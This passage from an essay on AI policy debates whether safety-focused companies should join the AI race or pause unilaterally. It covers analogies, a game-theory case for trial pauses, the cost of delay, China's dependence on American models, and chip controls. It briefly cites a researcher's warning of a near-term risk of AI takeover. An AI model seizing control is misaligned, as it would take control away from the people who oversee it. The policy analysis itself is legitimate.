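Alexander answered with analogies, which Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He said he had never suggested that people should press the better side to give in when bargaining fails.

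Pace offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia is arming to do it first, promising to then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. He asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

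A Ukrainian victory, in Alexander's analogy, carries no risk of killing everybody, but both sides in Pace's examples create the same kind of danger. Alexander's analogies fit if the careful company would be much safer than its rivals, and Pace's fit if it would be only slightly safer. Nobody has measured how much safer it would be, and the testers' doubts about Astra suggest that companies cannot yet measure this for their own models.

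| Who | Step at issue | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 4 | Taking part changes rivals for the better |
| Alexander and Decker | 3 | The rivals' version would be worse, which is more than the step requires |
| Buterin | The stronger form of 3 | Every side can say this about the others |
| Mowshowitz | 2, 4 and 5 | Racing uses up time, leaving has effects, and the work is probably wrong in itself |
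| Pace | 5 | A worse rival doesn't make it acceptable to build the same danger |
| Irving | 4 | A pause may lead rivals to pause |

Alexander and Decker don't need step 5, because they argue that the careful companies do good by taking part. If Buterin's objection succeeds, the companies lose that defence and have to rely on step 5.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving (2026), *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a better one. A leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps running smaller experiments meant to make AI more capable. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and invites others to help improve the definition.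 It moves the affected staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

In an assurance game, a company can justify a trial pause more easily than a permanent one. Suppose two companies face the same choice ten times and are now racing, which gives each of them 1 point a round, or 10 in all. One company holds back in the first round and gets nothing. If its rival then joins, both get 3 points in each of the other nine rounds, or 27 in total. If the rival refuses, the company goes back to racing and ends with 9. The trial has a higher expected score than racing throughout if the chance that the rival joins is more than 1 in 18, or about 6 per cent. If the company had promised to hold back for ever, it would get nothing if its rival never joined, so that chance would have to be more than 37 per cent.

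These figures rest on the assumption that every round matters equally. If one round decided the race, a company might never recover from missing it, so a trial pause carries the least risk while the decisive systems are still some way off.

Irving also rejected the idea that getting companies to promise to pause if others do must be easier than getting one company to pause. A conditional promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan has a similar difficulty later on, because the paused company must decide whether its rivals have really followed, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that they haven't. Better measurements would help. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well its basic models predict text, but rivals would have to trust the numbers.

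### The cost of delay

Some opponents of a pause don't rely on the replaceability argument, because they would want the work to go ahead even if nobody else would do it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Progress depends on steadily improving chips and a surge of investment, and wolajacy expects a halt to scare off investors. A pause would then probably become an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest.

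The economist Robin Hanson argues in *This Time Is Always Different*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that regions which blocked big changes have on average done badly. He says that people would learn little about AI during a pause because they learn mostly by using it, and that nobody has seen a committee block a technology until it seemed safe and then allow it. The recombinant DNA moratorium is a counterexample to the claim about committees, at least on a small scale, because biologists replaced most of it with safety precautions after seven months.

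These worries fit badly with the replacement claim. If a pause by the leading companies could end AI development for decades, other developers would not have carried on without them. However, someone can consistently hold that a global pause might last too long and that a pause by one company would achieve nothing, because these are different pauses.

Katja Grace's list of technologies that people held back is evidence that restraint can last, but she thinks a permanent stop to AI development is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it.

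The value of a few weeks depends on how near the danger is. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Christiano had judged that speeding up AI by a few days around 2018 did little harm, but Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reports that in November 2026 Christiano said there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". If Christiano is right, a pause now would come when he expects safety work to be most useful.

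### China

The argument about China is about whether a whole country should hold back, so it is a poor defence for an American company whose closest competitor is also American, since one law could bind both companies. It is a better argument against the third part of SURA, the claim that a worried country should act alone.

There is evidence for this argument. Chinese developers kept releasing models while OpenAI paused, and Alibaba released Qwen4 Max in November. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that month that both governments had refused to slow AI through regulation. Alexander had hoped that China would be more willing to agree because it was behind, and whoever is losing a race gains most from stopping it. In the race experiment described earlier, though, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

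ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, disputes the assumption that China would keep its present speed if the US slowed down. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they train their models on the output of American ones, copy proven American methods, and benefit from leaked ideas and stolen secrets. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

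The effect depends on how America slows down. If American companies keep building but hold each model for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or even widen. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, but less than people might expect, because each step forward takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each year of progress needed four times as much computing power as the year before, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall six months behind its old schedule.

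Neither case is a complete stop. If American companies halted altogether, Chinese ones could reach the present American level in perhaps six or seven months by copying what already exists. After that, they would have no one to follow and would probably advance more slowly. So the evidence supports some American regulation without a treaty, but gives much less support to an indefinite halt while China continues.

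A more drastic proposal would rely less on trust. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that this might halt frontier training for about ten years while people kept using existing AI. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so governments would have relatively few factories to watch. They would still have to deal with the training chips that companies already own and any that China learns to make.
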